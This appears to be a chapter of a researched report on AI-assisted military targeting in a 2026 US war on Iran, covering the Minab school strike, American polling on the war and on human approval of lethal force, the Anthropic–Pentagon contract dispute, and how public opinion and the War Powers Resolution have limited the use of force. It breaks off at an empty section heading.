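The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to search drone footage for militants' hideouts. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes the much broader role of its successor, the Maven Smart System, in Iran. The system combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. For each target, it identified the unit best placed to strike and proposed a plan, including the direction of attack and the munitions. Commanders could ask for a list of radar stations or missile batteries in order of strategic importance. After a strike, the system could review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. From late 2024 it used Claude, a language model from Anthropic, which later lost its military work over a dispute with the Pentagon.

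Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). The London think tank added that it was unclear how, and how much, the military was using AI.

According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), American and Israeli forces, with Maven's help, hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets hit by American forces in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day.

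That pace does not by itself rule out careful review. Checking 1,000 targets for ten minutes each would take about 167 hours, which seven officers at a time, working in shifts, could finish in a day. But officers who check a target against the database that produced it will not find an error in the database, however long they take. Critics also worry about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without examining it. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review each target. Critics repeated this concern at a September hearing covered in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

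Feldstein also thinks leaders confused the speed and number of strikes with progress towards victory. The war continued after Cooper reportedly told the White House in July that the military had nearly run out of targets.

### The school in Minab

At about 10:45 on the first morning of the war, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and had once been inside the base. Satellite images studied by Amnesty International show that a wall separating them appeared between 2013 and 2016 (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*).

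Counts of the dead vary. In the same week in March, Michigan Public (2026) reported at least 165 deaths and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) at least 175. KEYT repeated figures from Iranian state media that add up to 182. In September, *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime* (Yeung, 2026) gave Iranian officials' count as at least 156, including 120 children and 26 teachers. O'Connor still gave 156 in late November.

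On 7 March, President Trump said, without offering evidence, that Iran was responsible for the attack on the school. The next day the research group Bellingcat said it had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk striking next to the school. ProPublica reported that the United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks. Within days, officials described a preliminary assessment that found the United States at fault. *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Cooper told a congressional committee in May that the attack "correlated" with an American strike, and that Trump said in June that "nobody did that on purpose".

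In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime, and said the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target. A State Department official told CNN that the administration did not find the report credible.

### Outdated data and the role of AI

American investigators traced the strike to outdated information. Their findings reached Cooper's command in April, but officials wanted to look further because the failures went back years. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, describes two of the failures. The military had classified the building as part of an Iranian naval facility. An analyst flagged in 2019 that the site had changed, but the note never reached the people choosing targets because the computer systems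 did not communicate.

Accounts differ on what role AI played in the deadly school strike in Iran. Officials told *The New York Times* in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports the same from its own sources. In May, Klare called AI's role unclear but wrote that a preliminary military assessment had found that the site was added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. O'Connor lists over-reliance on AI among the reported causes, along with outdated intelligence and ignored warnings. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November.

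Much of this evidence comes from unnamed officials, and a military that is investing heavily in AI has reason to blame people rather than software. Still, the outdated record, which was years old when the war began, is the best-supported cause. It is less clear whether a slower process would have caught the mistake. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience unchallenged false assumptions often led to civilian deaths, and that AI that simply copies current military practice can speed up such errors.

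The public therefore received a confusing account of what AI had done. People who turned against AI targeting because of Minab may have been blaming software for an unread note, and those who dismissed the concern may have been relying on officials' assurances. Semafor suggested that the early rush to blame AI shows that people will judge deaths caused by automation differently from deaths caused by humans, even if automated weapons are safer overall. This fits psychologists' finding that people forgive machines less readily, but Semafor based its suggestion on first reactions to the strike, not on a poll.

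### No rally

Presidents often gain approval at the start of a war or crisis, which political scientists call the rally-round-the-flag effect. Jimmy Carter's approval rose 26 points after the seizure of the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, and George W. Bush's rose 39 points after the attacks of 11 September 2001. *War with No Rally-Round-the-Flag* (Ramsay and Gallagher, 2026) reviewed polls from the first two months of the Iran war and found no similar rise. Trump's average approval was 41% just before the attack and 39% on 7 April, when the two sides announced a ceasefire.

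Support for the war itself was highest in the first days. The table shows most of the general approval questions that Ramsay and Gallagher list, followed by two polls from July.

| Dates, 2026 | Pollster | What the question described | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February–1 March | CNN | Decision to take military action | 41% |
| 28 February–2 March | Fox News | Current military action | 50% |
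| 2–4 March | Marist | Military action | 44% |
| 6–8 March | Quinnipiac | Military action | 40% |
| 13–15 March | Ipsos | Military strikes | 38% |
| 17 March | YouGov | Attacks on Iran | 35% |
| 27–29 March | Reuters/Ipsos | Military strikes | 35% |
| 7 April | YouGov | War with Iran | 34% |
| 20 April | YouGov | War with Iran | 31% |
| 23–27 July | Quinnipiac | Military action | 34% |
| 24–26 July | Reuters/Ipsos | The war | One in three |

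Much of the apparent fall in support for the war, from 50% to 31% in seven weeks, comes from comparing different pollsters and questions. Ramsay and Gallagher found that questions using the word "war" drew less support than those using "military action" or "strikes". Individual pollsters recorded smaller declines. Support fell six points in Quinnipiac's polls between March and July, about five in Ipsos's over a similar period, and four in YouGov's between mid-March and 20 April.

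Quinnipiac University's *6 in 10 Voters Oppose U.S. Military Action in Iran* (2026) gives the July poll a margin of error of 4.1 points. If the March poll had the same margin, a change would have to exceed about 5.8 points to be statistically significant, so the six-point drop is barely significant. But all three pollsters found a decline, so some of it is probably real.

Erickson and Lange (2026), in *Just one in three Americans back Iran war*, call the July approval figure in the Reuters/Ipsos polls the lowest since the war's early days, which implies that an earlier reading was at least as low. Approval in those polls had never reached 40%, according to The Jerusalem Post's *One in three American back US, Iran war*. The war was unpopular when it started and probably a little more so by July.

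Later polls show no recovery in support for the war. Navigator Research's *Six Months into the War with Iran, Opposition Hits a New High* (2026) put opposition at 54%, the highest in Navigator's series, though below Quinnipiac's 60% on a different question. In late September, nearly two-thirds of Americans said the United States was not winning (Agiesta, 2026, *Republican support for Trump's handling of war in Iran shows cracks*).

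The Republicans lost ground in the midterm elections on 3 November, and O'Connor reports that Trump acknowledged the war had probably contributed. A week later, Press TV's *Poll shows Americans three times more likely to reject candidates supporting war* (2026) reported on a YouGov poll for the Institute for Global Affairs, a research group. Press TV is an Iranian state broadcaster with an obvious interest in that headline, so its report is weak evidence of how much the war affected votes.

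Americans also kept paying attention to the war. Navigator found that 77% were hearing news of it after six months. Unlike reports of the boat strikes, news of the war did not have to compete with larger stories.

### Few soldiers at risk, but little support

Theories that attribute falling support for a war to soldiers' deaths predict that a war in which few Americans die will start out popular and stay popular. The Iran war was a good test because the United States fought mainly with aircraft and missiles and had sent no invading army. Ideally, the test would compare each poll with the number of Americans killed by that date, but neither Ramsay and Gallagher nor the pollsters give those totals. The review mentions only "several" American deaths in late July, after both sides had increased their strikes.

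The prediction fails even without the totals, because support was low from the start. CNN's poll found 60% disapproving within the war's first two days. In late April, an ABC News/Washington Post poll found that 36% of Americans thought using force had been the right thing to do. Mueller's equation for the Korean War associates that level of support with about 186,000 Americans killed, wounded or missing, far more than in the Iran war.

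Small Wars Journal's *American Public Sours to Iran War [Much] Faster Than Vietnam* (2026) makes the same contrast with older wars. In July, disapproval of the decision to attack Iran exceeded approval by 30 points in an Economist/YouGov poll, a gap that took six years to develop during the Vietnam War. Support for the war in Afghanistan began at 90% and took 13 years to fall below half, by which time about 2,000 Americans had died.

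Danger to soldiers still affected people's answers. In an AP-NORC poll in March, 33% favoured air strikes on military targets in Iran and only 12% favoured sending ground troops. In a Quinnipiac poll in July, 34% supported the military action and 19% would have supported ground troops. Keeping soldiers out of Iran may have added 15 to 20 points of support. But AP-NORC asked about ground troops last, and Ramsay and Gallagher think some people may have rejected that option because they had just accepted others.

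Ramsay and Gallagher connect American deaths with a change in opinion only once, noting that Trump's approval began falling again in late July after several Americans died. This is consistent with Gartner's experiments, which suggest that the public reacts to sudden increases in losses. But the ceasefire had also just collapsed, and approval of a president is not the same as support for a war.

The war's purpose explains the low starting point better. In early March, 59% of voters told Quinnipiac that Iran had not posed an imminent military threat, and in CNN's opening poll only 27% thought the United States had made enough diplomatic effort. Klarevas's reasoning seemed to imply that Americans would accept almost any war in which no soldiers died, but the Iran polls suggest that they can reject a war with few American deaths if its purpose does not convince them.

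Drone strikes in Pakistan and Yemen also put few Americans in danger, yet between 52% and 62% of Americans approved of them in Pew's polls. The drone campaign had no noticeable effect on most Americans, whereas the Iran war raised fuel prices and, according to Xinhua's *Only 1 in 3 Americans supports war against Iran* (2026), had cost $37.5 billion by late July. When soldiers' lives are not at stake, other costs may limit public support instead.

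### Fuel prices, goals, party and length

News reports mostly attributed the war's unpopularity to petrol prices, which rose after Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for much of the Gulf's oil. Prices cannot explain why a majority opposed the war on its first weekend, before drivers could have felt the increase, but they may explain some of the later decline in support. In late March, 66% of Americans expected petrol prices to get worse, and by July 54% of voters blamed Trump "a lot" for the increase. AP's *Americans turn against Iran war* (2026) also described widespread concern about petrol prices.

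In early March, near the start of the war, 62% of voters said the administration had not clearly explained its reasons for the military action. In late July, 69% of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that Trump had not clearly explained the goals. Four in ten Republicans agreed, yet 74% of Republicans in Quinnipiac's poll that month supported the military action. If both figures hold for Republicans as a whole, at least 14% of Republicans supported a war whose goals they thought Trump had not clearly explained (74 + 40 − 100).

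Party explains far more of the difference between one American and another. The table shows answers to three questions in Quinnipiac's July poll.

| | Support the military action | Think the US is winning | Blame Trump a lot for petrol prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 74% | 69% | 11% |
| Independents | 26% | 30% | 59% |
| Democrats | 5% | 8% | 88% |
| All voters | 34% | 36% | 54% |

Overall support for the war was also close to approval of Trump, which was 32% in the same poll. In early March, 40% had supported the war and 42% had approved of Trump as commander in chief. Many people may have answered questions about Iran based on their opinion of the president. That would help explain why there was no rally, since most of the country already disapproved of him.

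The theory of elite cues offers a similar explanation, though Democratic leaders spoke out less than it might suggest. Ramsay and Gallagher found that these leaders mostly focused on requiring Congress's approval, which polls showed was popular, and offered no alternative policy on Iran. Four in five Democratic voters opposed the war anyway. These voters either needed little guidance from their leaders or took Trump's support as a cue to oppose it.

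Expectations about the war's length changed much more than support did. The share of voters who thought it would last about another year or longer rose from 32% in mid-April to 55% in late July, while support fell six points between March and July. Most of the people who came to expect a long war may already have opposed it. Some supporters evidently kept backing the war even though they expected it to be long.

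The table also fits the account of Gelpi and his colleagues, since within each party support for the war and belief that the United States is winning differ by no more than five points. Berinsky and Druckman's objection also applies, because loyalty to Trump could explain both answers. Still, 13,000 strikes in 38 days did not persuade most Americans that the United States was winning. If Gelpi and his colleagues are right, AI that helps an army hit more targets will do little to raise public support unless the strikes also seem to be achieving something.

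Party affiliation and doubts about the war's purpose best explain why it was unpopular at the outset, because both were present before the costs mounted. Fuel prices, American deaths and the collapse of the ceasefire are all plausible causes of the later drop in support of about five points. Their separate contributions can't be determined because they overlapped in time and no pollster separated their effects by experiment.

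### What pollsters did not ask

None of the questions that Ramsay and Gallagher discuss mentions AI, targeting software or the school in Minab. Quinnipiac's July poll covered Iran, immigration, the economy and food safety, but not the use of AI in the war. These polls therefore cannot show whether Americans accept AI-assisted targeting, or whether Minab made them less willing to accept it.

The timing is another reason not to treat opposition to the war as opposition to AI. Most Americans in CNN's poll disapproved of the war on its first weekend, days before *The Washington Post* reported on AI's role in the air campaign and before evidence emerged of American responsibility for Minab. Support slipped over the following weeks as reports about the school accumulated, but fuel prices were also rising.

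The nine-country survey by Jungherr and colleagues could serve as a baseline for a better test because it ended before most respondents could have known about Maven's role in Iran. Asking new samples of Americans the survey's question about AI that identifies targets for air strikes would show whether acceptance has changed since then, although it could not separate the effect of Minab from that of the war as a whole.

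In early March, Quinnipiac told voters that American and Israeli strikes had killed Khamenei and more than 40 other Iranian leaders, and asked whether the killings were justified. Voters said they were, by 48% to 43%, although only 40% supported the military action. O'Connor includes Khamenei among the targets that forces struck with Maven's help. Quinnipiac did not mention the software, and respondents were probably judging Khamenei more than the method, but at least some voters who did not support the war approved of one of its best-known AI-assisted strikes.

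## American polls on human approval of lethal force, 2025 and 2026

The polls on the Iran war left out the software that helped choose its targets, but in the same weeks other pollsters asked Americans directly about AI and lethal force. Most did so because of a public dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which made the language model that Maven had been using.

### The Anthropic dispute

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI won Pentagon contracts for AI work in July 2025, Axios reported. According to Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline in late February 2026 to grant the military broader access to its Claude models or lose its $200 million contract. Anthropic insisted that the military not use Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use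 the models for any lawful purpose, which could include autonomous weapons because US policy does not prohibit them.

In early March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that typically goes to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). Anthropic sued, arguing that the government was punishing it for its views on autonomous warfare and surveillance and had skipped the normal process for cancelling contracts.

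Two courts have since disagreed. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled for Anthropic. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that Lin found no meaningful threat to national security in Anthropic's products and considered the designation "unlawful retaliation". Days later, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said that Anthropic remained a supply-chain risk, according to Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says* (2026).

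On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon, two votes to one, in a separate suit. The majority found that the department had enough evidence to conclude that Claude's built-in restrictions, together with the unresolved contract dispute, could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a company that openly enforces limits on its product is not the kind of risk the law covers. Lin's ruling on a parallel designation remained in effect after the appeal. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

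### Support for a human decision

On 25 February, three days before the first strikes on Iran, the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 adults online for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology. In ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), 79% of respondents, including 81% of both Democrats and Republicans, said a human should always make the final decision to use lethal force.

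In the same poll, 75% said AI was not yet reliable enough to make life-or-death military decisions without human oversight. At least 54% of respondents held both views (79 + 75 − 100). The doubt about reliability concerns current technology, so better results could remove it for many of the people who wanted a human decision. Some of them may also object on principle and would still want a person in charge of a reliable machine.

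Morning Consult polled another 2,200 adults on 6–8 March for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for safeguards on AI and wants Congress to guarantee operators five seconds to think. In the group's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 73% supported requiring that "a human operator must approve the use of lethal force" before an AI-powered system could take a life, and 12% opposed it.

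ITIF and Americans for Responsible Innovation want different things from government, so the similar results of their polls make it less likely that either sponsor skewed the findings. But both used the same polling firm, so any flaw in its online samples would affect both polls. The six-point gap between 79% and 73% is more than chance would produce, but it is poor evidence that the first week of the war weakened support for human control, because the questions differed. ITIF's statement covered any use of lethal force, while the March question proposed a legal requirement for AI systems.

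Americans for Responsible Innovation asked about the human-approval requirement twice in the same questionnaire, in almost the same words, and 1,589 and 1,605 of the 2,200 respondents supported it. Reversing the question changed the result more. When Morning Consult asked whether AI weapons should ever be allowed to decide on their own to take a life, 57% said no, 29% said yes and 14% were not sure. At least 15% of the sample therefore favoured the requirement but did not reject weapons that would break it.

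Some of those people may have agreed with whatever the question proposed. The poll's other questions on lethal force all proposed human control, while this one proposed giving it up. The format may also have confused a few respondents, because a yes-or-no question had answers running from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". The 57% is probably closer than the 73% to the share with a settled objection, and 46% of the sample disagreed strongly.

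It is also unclear from the poll whether people want a change of policy, because respondents were not told that the United States has no rule requiring human approval of each strike. Anyone who assumed it had one was supporting what they believed was current policy. In *New Poll*, the group's announcement, Rocco presents the results as concerns among "American voters", although only 1,718 of the 2,200 adults polled were voters.

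### Developing the weapons

Americans' answers on whether the country should build AI weapons are much less stable than their answers on whether a person should approve the killing. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project surveyed 3,128 adults from Gallup's web panel between 25 April and 5 May 2025. The project is a nonprofit founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt that works to keep the United States ahead of China in AI. Vigers and Lall's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* reports that 39% supported developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons for military conflicts and 48% were opposed. When respondents were asked to suppose that other nations were developing them first, 53% were in favour and 32% against.

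Strong support rose from 12% to 25%, so the rival's effect was not limited to undecided respondents. The poll's partner has an obvious interest in this finding, but independent evidence points the same way, including the experiment by DiGiuseppe and colleagues. In a 2018 Brookings poll, support for developing AI for warfare rose by 15 points when respondents imagined adversaries doing so, close to the 14-point rise Gallup found seven years later. The questions differed and neither poll was an experiment, but the two results give no sign that Americans have become more or less responsive to foreign competition.

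ITIF, unlike Gallup, let respondents support research on AI-controlled weapons without supporting their deployment. In its poll, 49% chose that option, 21% wanted the United States to develop and deploy the weapons, and 13% opposed even researching them. Support for deployment was 35% among Republicans and 16% among Democrats. But 71% of all respondents agreed that the country should "research and develop" such weapons to understand them and defend against enemies who might use them, even if it chose not to deploy them.

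Within ten months, polls found that 21%, 39%, 53% or 71% of Americans favoured developing AI weapons, depending on the wording of the question. The highest figure came from a question that mentioned an enemy and ruled out deployment. This is a practical problem for a legislature because weapons programmes usually start as research, and voters who accept research on the understanding that nobody will use the results have no say over the later decision to use them.

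In Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026), the memo on the ITIF poll, 54% of respondents were very concerned about weapons that select and fire on targets without human involvement, and nearly as many, 53%, were very concerned about other nations using AI against the United States. Someone with both concerns could support either a ban or an arms programme, depending on which concern a politician raises.

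### AI that selects targets

The Quinnipiac University Poll asked about the use of AI closest to what Maven was doing in Iran. It surveyed 1,397 adults by telephone on 19–23 March 2026, in the fourth week of the war. In *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 36% supported the military using AI to select military targets and 51% opposed it. On military surveillance for security purposes, 45% were in favour and 44% against.

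The question did not mention Iran, the school in Minab or whether a person would approve the targets. Respondents could have taken "select" to mean that software draws up a list for an officer, as in decision support, or that it makes the choice itself. If most took it to mean drawing up a list, a majority rejected a practice that Admiral Cooper tried to make acceptable with his assurance about human decisions. If they thought the software made the choice, the result mostly repeats their opposition to machines that decide alone. Quinnipiac had not asked this question before, so the poll cannot show whether the war changed opinion.

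Republicans supported AI target selection by 56% to 27%, and Democrats opposed it by 72% to 20%. That 36-point gap in support was smaller than the 69-point gap in support for the war in Quinnipiac's July poll on Iran. Because more than a quarter of Republicans opposed AI target selection, and Republican support for it was 18 points lower than for the war in July, their answers did not just reflect confidence in the president.

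Support for AI target selection was lower among younger people, at 24% in Generation Z (born 1997 to 2008) and 27% among millennials (born 1981 to 1996), compared with 49% among baby boomers. Vigers and Lall also found in 2025 that older adults were more willing to build AI-enabled weapons. In the 2017 Ipsos poll, however, Americans under 35 were more favourable than older Americans.

Most people under 35 in 2017 were millennials, so the generation most open to the weapons when they were hypothetical may since have become one of the most opposed. Tolerance would then have eroded, bringing opinion on AI weapons into line with opinion on drone strikes, which young adults liked least. But Ipsos asked online about weapons that act alone, while Quinnipiac asked by telephone about using AI to choose targets. Young adults also lean Democratic, and in March 2026 a Republican president was using the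 software in an unpopular war. The war can't fully explain their opposition, since Gallup interviewed people ten months before it started.

### Who should set the limits

Democrats and Republicans agreed on human control in principle but disagreed about the company that had insisted on it. Three polls asked whether AI companies may limit how the military uses their products.

| Poll, 2026 | Choice offered | All | Democrats | Republicans |
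|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF, 25 February | Companies may restrict uses such as autonomous weapons, or must give full access | 53% to 29% | 58% for companies | 43% for companies |
| YouGov for *The Economist*, 6–9 March | Companies may restrict military use, or the military may use the tools as it wants | 44% to 25% | 64% to 10% | 24% to 47% |
| Change Research, 8–12 March | Anthropic's position or Hegseth's | 47% to 31% | 78% to 4% | 14% to 62% |

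Republican support for the companies' side was 43% in the first poll and 14% in the last, two weeks later. By then the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a risk, and the Change Research question named Hegseth, a member of a Republican cabinet. The theory of elite cues predicts that either change would lower Republican support, because people with no opinion of a contract clause usually have an opinion of the politician arguing about it. Some of the drop may come from differences between the samples, since Change Research surveyed 1,541 registered voters and the other two polls surveyed adults.

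When the dispute began, 56% of respondents in the ITIF poll had heard little or nothing about it and 12% had heard a lot. Americans for Responsible Innovation asked what the government should do about a company that refused. In that poll, 41% wanted the government to negotiate limits or safeguards, 16% wanted it to ban the company from doing business in the country, 12% wanted it to force the company to comply, and 31% were unsure.

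Support for Anthropic coexisted with low trust in the AI industry. Only 14% of ITIF's respondents trusted AI companies most with decisions about AI, the same share as chose the military, while 22% chose an independent review board. A company's refusal is a weak substitute for a law, because a government can buy from a competitor.

### More use, more doubt

Quinnipiac did repeat some broader questions about AI, and the answers bear on whether people grow more comfortable with the technology as they use it. From April 2025 to March 2026, the share of Americans who had used AI to research something rose from 37% to 51%, and the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. If the earlier poll had about the same margin of error as the later one, both rises are far larger than the roughly five points needed to distinguish a change from chance.

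Opinion had stopped worsening by the autumn. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a September release under the same title, found that 53% expected more harm. It also found that 52% were more worried about people using AI to do harm, while 33% were more worried about AI agents acting on their own. Requiring human approval may do little to reassure those 52%, since the person giving it could be someone they fear.

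Comparing people by how much they use AI gives a different impression from comparing years. In the YouGov poll, 39% of regular AI users expected it to have good effects on society and 26% expected bad ones. Among people who had never used AI or seen anyone use it, 2% expected good effects and 60% expected mostly bad ones. People who expected good effects were split on whether companies could restrict military use, while those who expected bad effects favoured restrictions by 52% to 18%.

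AI users are more optimistic than non-users, yet the country became less optimistic as use spread. This could happen if optimists took up AI first, or if news about jobs and safety made everyone less optimistic while using AI made only some people more so. Jungherr and colleagues expect arguments over civilian AI to affect opinion of its military uses. By that reasoning, support for AI weapons should have fallen over the past two years, but no American poll has asked the public the same question about them close enough before and after the change in mood to check.

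### American readings since 2013

The table lists the main American poll results on AI weapons since Carpenter's survey. For the ITIF poll, "Against" includes both people who wanted research only and those who wanted none.

| Survey | Date | What people were for or against | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter | 2013 | The trend towards using autonomous robotic weapons in war | 26% | 55% |
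| Horowitz | 2015 | The US developing autonomous weapons | 38% | 48% |
| Ipsos | January 2017 | Using autonomous weapons in war | about 30% | 45% |
| Brookings | August 2018 | Developing AI technologies for warfare | 30% | 39% |
| Horowitz and colleagues | Autumn 2018 | Autonomous weapons | 41% | n/a |
| Ipsos | End of 2018 | Using autonomous weapons in war | n/a | 52% |
| Horowitz and colleagues | 2020 | Autonomous weapons | 31% | n/a |
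| Ipsos | End of 2020 | Using autonomous weapons in war | n/a | 55% |
| Vigers and Lall | Spring 2025 | The US developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons | 39% | 48% |
| ITIF | February 2026 | Developing and deploying AI-controlled weapons | 21% | 62% |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | March 2026 | Ever letting AI weapons decide alone to take a life | 29% | 57% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | March 2026 | The military using AI to select targets | 36% | 51% |

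Opponents outnumber supporters in every row that gives both figures, and the share of supporters rises and falls with no overall trend. Only two question wordings appear more than once in the table, those of Ipsos and of Horowitz and colleagues, and both series end in 2020. The two series differ on how much support fell after 2018.

For the years since, the best available comparison is between polls that happened to ask similar questions. Horowitz in 2015 and Gallup in 2025 both asked about the United States developing autonomous weapons, and the results were almost the same, at 38% to 48% and 39% to 48%. Carpenter in 2013 and Americans for Responsible Innovation in 2026 both asked about machines that kill without a human decision, and opposition was 55% and 57%, a difference that could be due to chance.

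These matches suggest that opinion has stayed roughly level, but the matches are loose. Horowitz's sample was not representative, and Carpenter's respondents judged a trend in warfare, while those in 2026 judged what should be allowed. These differences could conceal a real change of five or even ten points.

Support for human control may have grown. In 2013, 53% backed the campaign for a treaty requiring human involvement in decisions to kill, and in 2026, 73% supported an American requirement. Part of the 20-point difference must come from the questions, because a person can support an American rule but distrust a treaty, or support the rule but be unsure about a campaign. The two figures are still evidence against the idea that Americans gave up on human control as AI spread through their daily lives and armed forces.

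These surveys cannot rule out that the public is hardening to civilian deaths, since none of them measured the reaction to such deaths at two dates. An annual survey with a stable method, such as the Reagan Foundation's, could measure that reaction and include a fixed question on human approval. With 2,200 respondents a year, the size of the March sample, it could detect a change of about three percentage points in the share who want a person to approve each killing.

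## How public opinion has limited the use of force, 1973 to 2026

Most Americans tell pollsters that a person should approve each killing, but officials are free to ignore them. Public opinion limits the use of force only when it changes what officials do, and it has sometimes done so even in campaigns that put few soldiers in danger.

In the summer of 1973, Congress cut off money for the American bombing of Cambodia. The bombing put few Americans at risk because the last US combat troops had left neighbouring Vietnam in March, but most of the public had long thought the war a mistake. The Watergate scandal had also weakened President Richard Nixon, so public opinion was not the only pressure on him.

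Forty years later President Barack Obama asked Congress to authorise missile strikes on Syria, whose government had killed hundreds of people with nerve gas. He did not propose sending ground troops. Gallup found 36% of Americans in favour and 51% against, and the British House of Commons had already voted 285 to 272 against taking part. Facing probable defeat in the House of Representatives, Obama postponed the vote and accepted a Russian plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons. His drone strikes in Pakistan and Yemen continued. Most Americans approved of those, and Congress did not have to vote on them.

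### From a poll answer to a decision

Public opinion usually restrains a government's use of force only if people know about it, care about it, and hear someone contest it, and if officials heed the public.

Secrecy can keep the public from knowing how force is used. For years the CIA refused to acknowledge its drone programme. AI in targeting is harder to see than a drone, because the damage looks the same whether an analyst or a program proposed the target. Americans learned of Maven's role in Iran from reporters, only after the bombing had begun.

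People can also know about a campaign but pay it little attention, as about half of Americans did with drones in early 2013. Whether they hear criticism of it depends largely on politicians. The political scientist Lance Bennett argued in 1990 that reporters "index" their coverage to the debate among officials, so a policy that both parties accept receives little criticism in the news. Drone strikes under Obama fit that description. Criticism from outside government can still lower approval, as Kreps and Wallace found, but only among people who hear it.

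Officials sometimes hold back before the public reacts. The political scientist V. O. Key wrote in 1961 about latent opinion, the reaction that politicians expect if the public starts paying attention. General Shelton's "Dover test" was a guess about how the public would react to flag-draped coffins. This kind of restraint leaves little trace in polls or votes, so the public record probably understates how much opinion matters. Officials hold back this way only if they believe that the public could start paying attention again.

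### How officials respond to polls

When policy matches the polls, the government may be following public opinion or leading it. In 2020 Michael Tomz, Jessica Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo published an experiment that tested whether public opinion affects politicians' decisions about force. They asked members of Israel's parliament to consider a military crisis and randomly varied what each member read about public opinion. Members were more willing to use force when they read that the public favoured it, and they expected serious political damage if they defied the public.

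The same researchers asked Israeli and American citizens to choose between invented parties or candidates, and security policy influenced their choices about as much as economic policy did. Voters can therefore affect decisions about war by electing different leaders, even if current leaders ignore public opinion.

Jonathan Chu and Stefano Recchia found in 2022 that showing polling data to British members of parliament changed their views on Britain's military presence in the South China Sea. In a 2021 study, Erik Lin-Greenberg found that public opposition made military officers wary of recommending force. *Too brutal for war* cites both studies, along with a 2025 study by Smetana and colleagues in which public preferences affected policymakers' willingness to support using nuclear weapons.

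These studies make it hard to argue that officials ignore the public altogether. But the officials were answering questionnaires, where following the public had no consequences, and the Israeli and British legislators were given a clear account of what the public wanted. A senator looking for the public's view of the boat strikes in October 2025 could have found either 27% or 71% approval and chosen the more convenient figure.

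If, as the Israeli result suggests, legislators become readier to use force when the public favours it, a public that had hardened to automated killing would stop objecting and would also make its representatives more willing to authorise it.

The experiments also treat the public as one body, but politicians answer to particular voters. In July 2026 most American voters opposed the military action in Iran but most Republicans supported it, so a Republican senator could ignore the national majority and still follow the voters who would decide the next primary. PBS reported that many Republicans in Congress privately questioned the handling of the war but knew that voting against it could hurt them politically. When four House Republicans voted against it in June, President Donald Trump called them "GRANDSTANDERS!"

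### Sixty days and the word "hostilities"

In November 1973 Congress passed the War Powers Resolution, its main legal tool for stopping a war, over Nixon's veto. A president who sends forces into hostilities must report to Congress within 48 hours. After another 60 days the president must withdraw them unless Congress has authorised the operation, but may take up to 30 more days if the forces need that long to leave safely. The limit is meant to work without public outcry, since an unauthorised war becomes unlawful if Congress does nothing.

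The War Powers Resolution does not define "hostilities", and in 2011 the Obama administration relied on this to continue its military operation in Libya without authorisation from Congress. American aircraft had begun bombing Libya on 19 March as part of an international campaign, and the law's 60-day limit ran out in May. In June, Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, told senators that the operation did not amount to hostilities in the law's sense. He argued that the mission was limited, American forces were in little danger, the fighting was unlikely to escalate, and the means were modest, mostly refuelling and surveillance for allies, with some strikes by drones and other aircraft.

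Senior lawyers at the Pentagon and the Justice Department reportedly disagreed, and Obama sided with Koh. The House then voted 295 to 123 against authorising the campaign and, on the same day, 238 to 180 against a bill to restrict its funding. The bombing went on until October.

The Trump administration used a narrower version of Koh's argument for the boat strikes. Koh had relied on four features of the Libyan operation, while the administration relied almost entirely on the safety of American forces. It had notified Congress in early September 2025, so the 60 days expired in early November. The head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel reportedly told lawmakers that the strikes were not hostilities because the military launched them mostly with drones, from ships too far away for the boats' crews to endanger any American.

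On this reading, the law applies less to an army as it makes its own side safer. Theories of casualty sensitivity predict that voters will also object less when no soldiers die. An armed force that replaces crews with machines could therefore weaken both the legal and the political limits on its use of force.

### Congress and the Iran war

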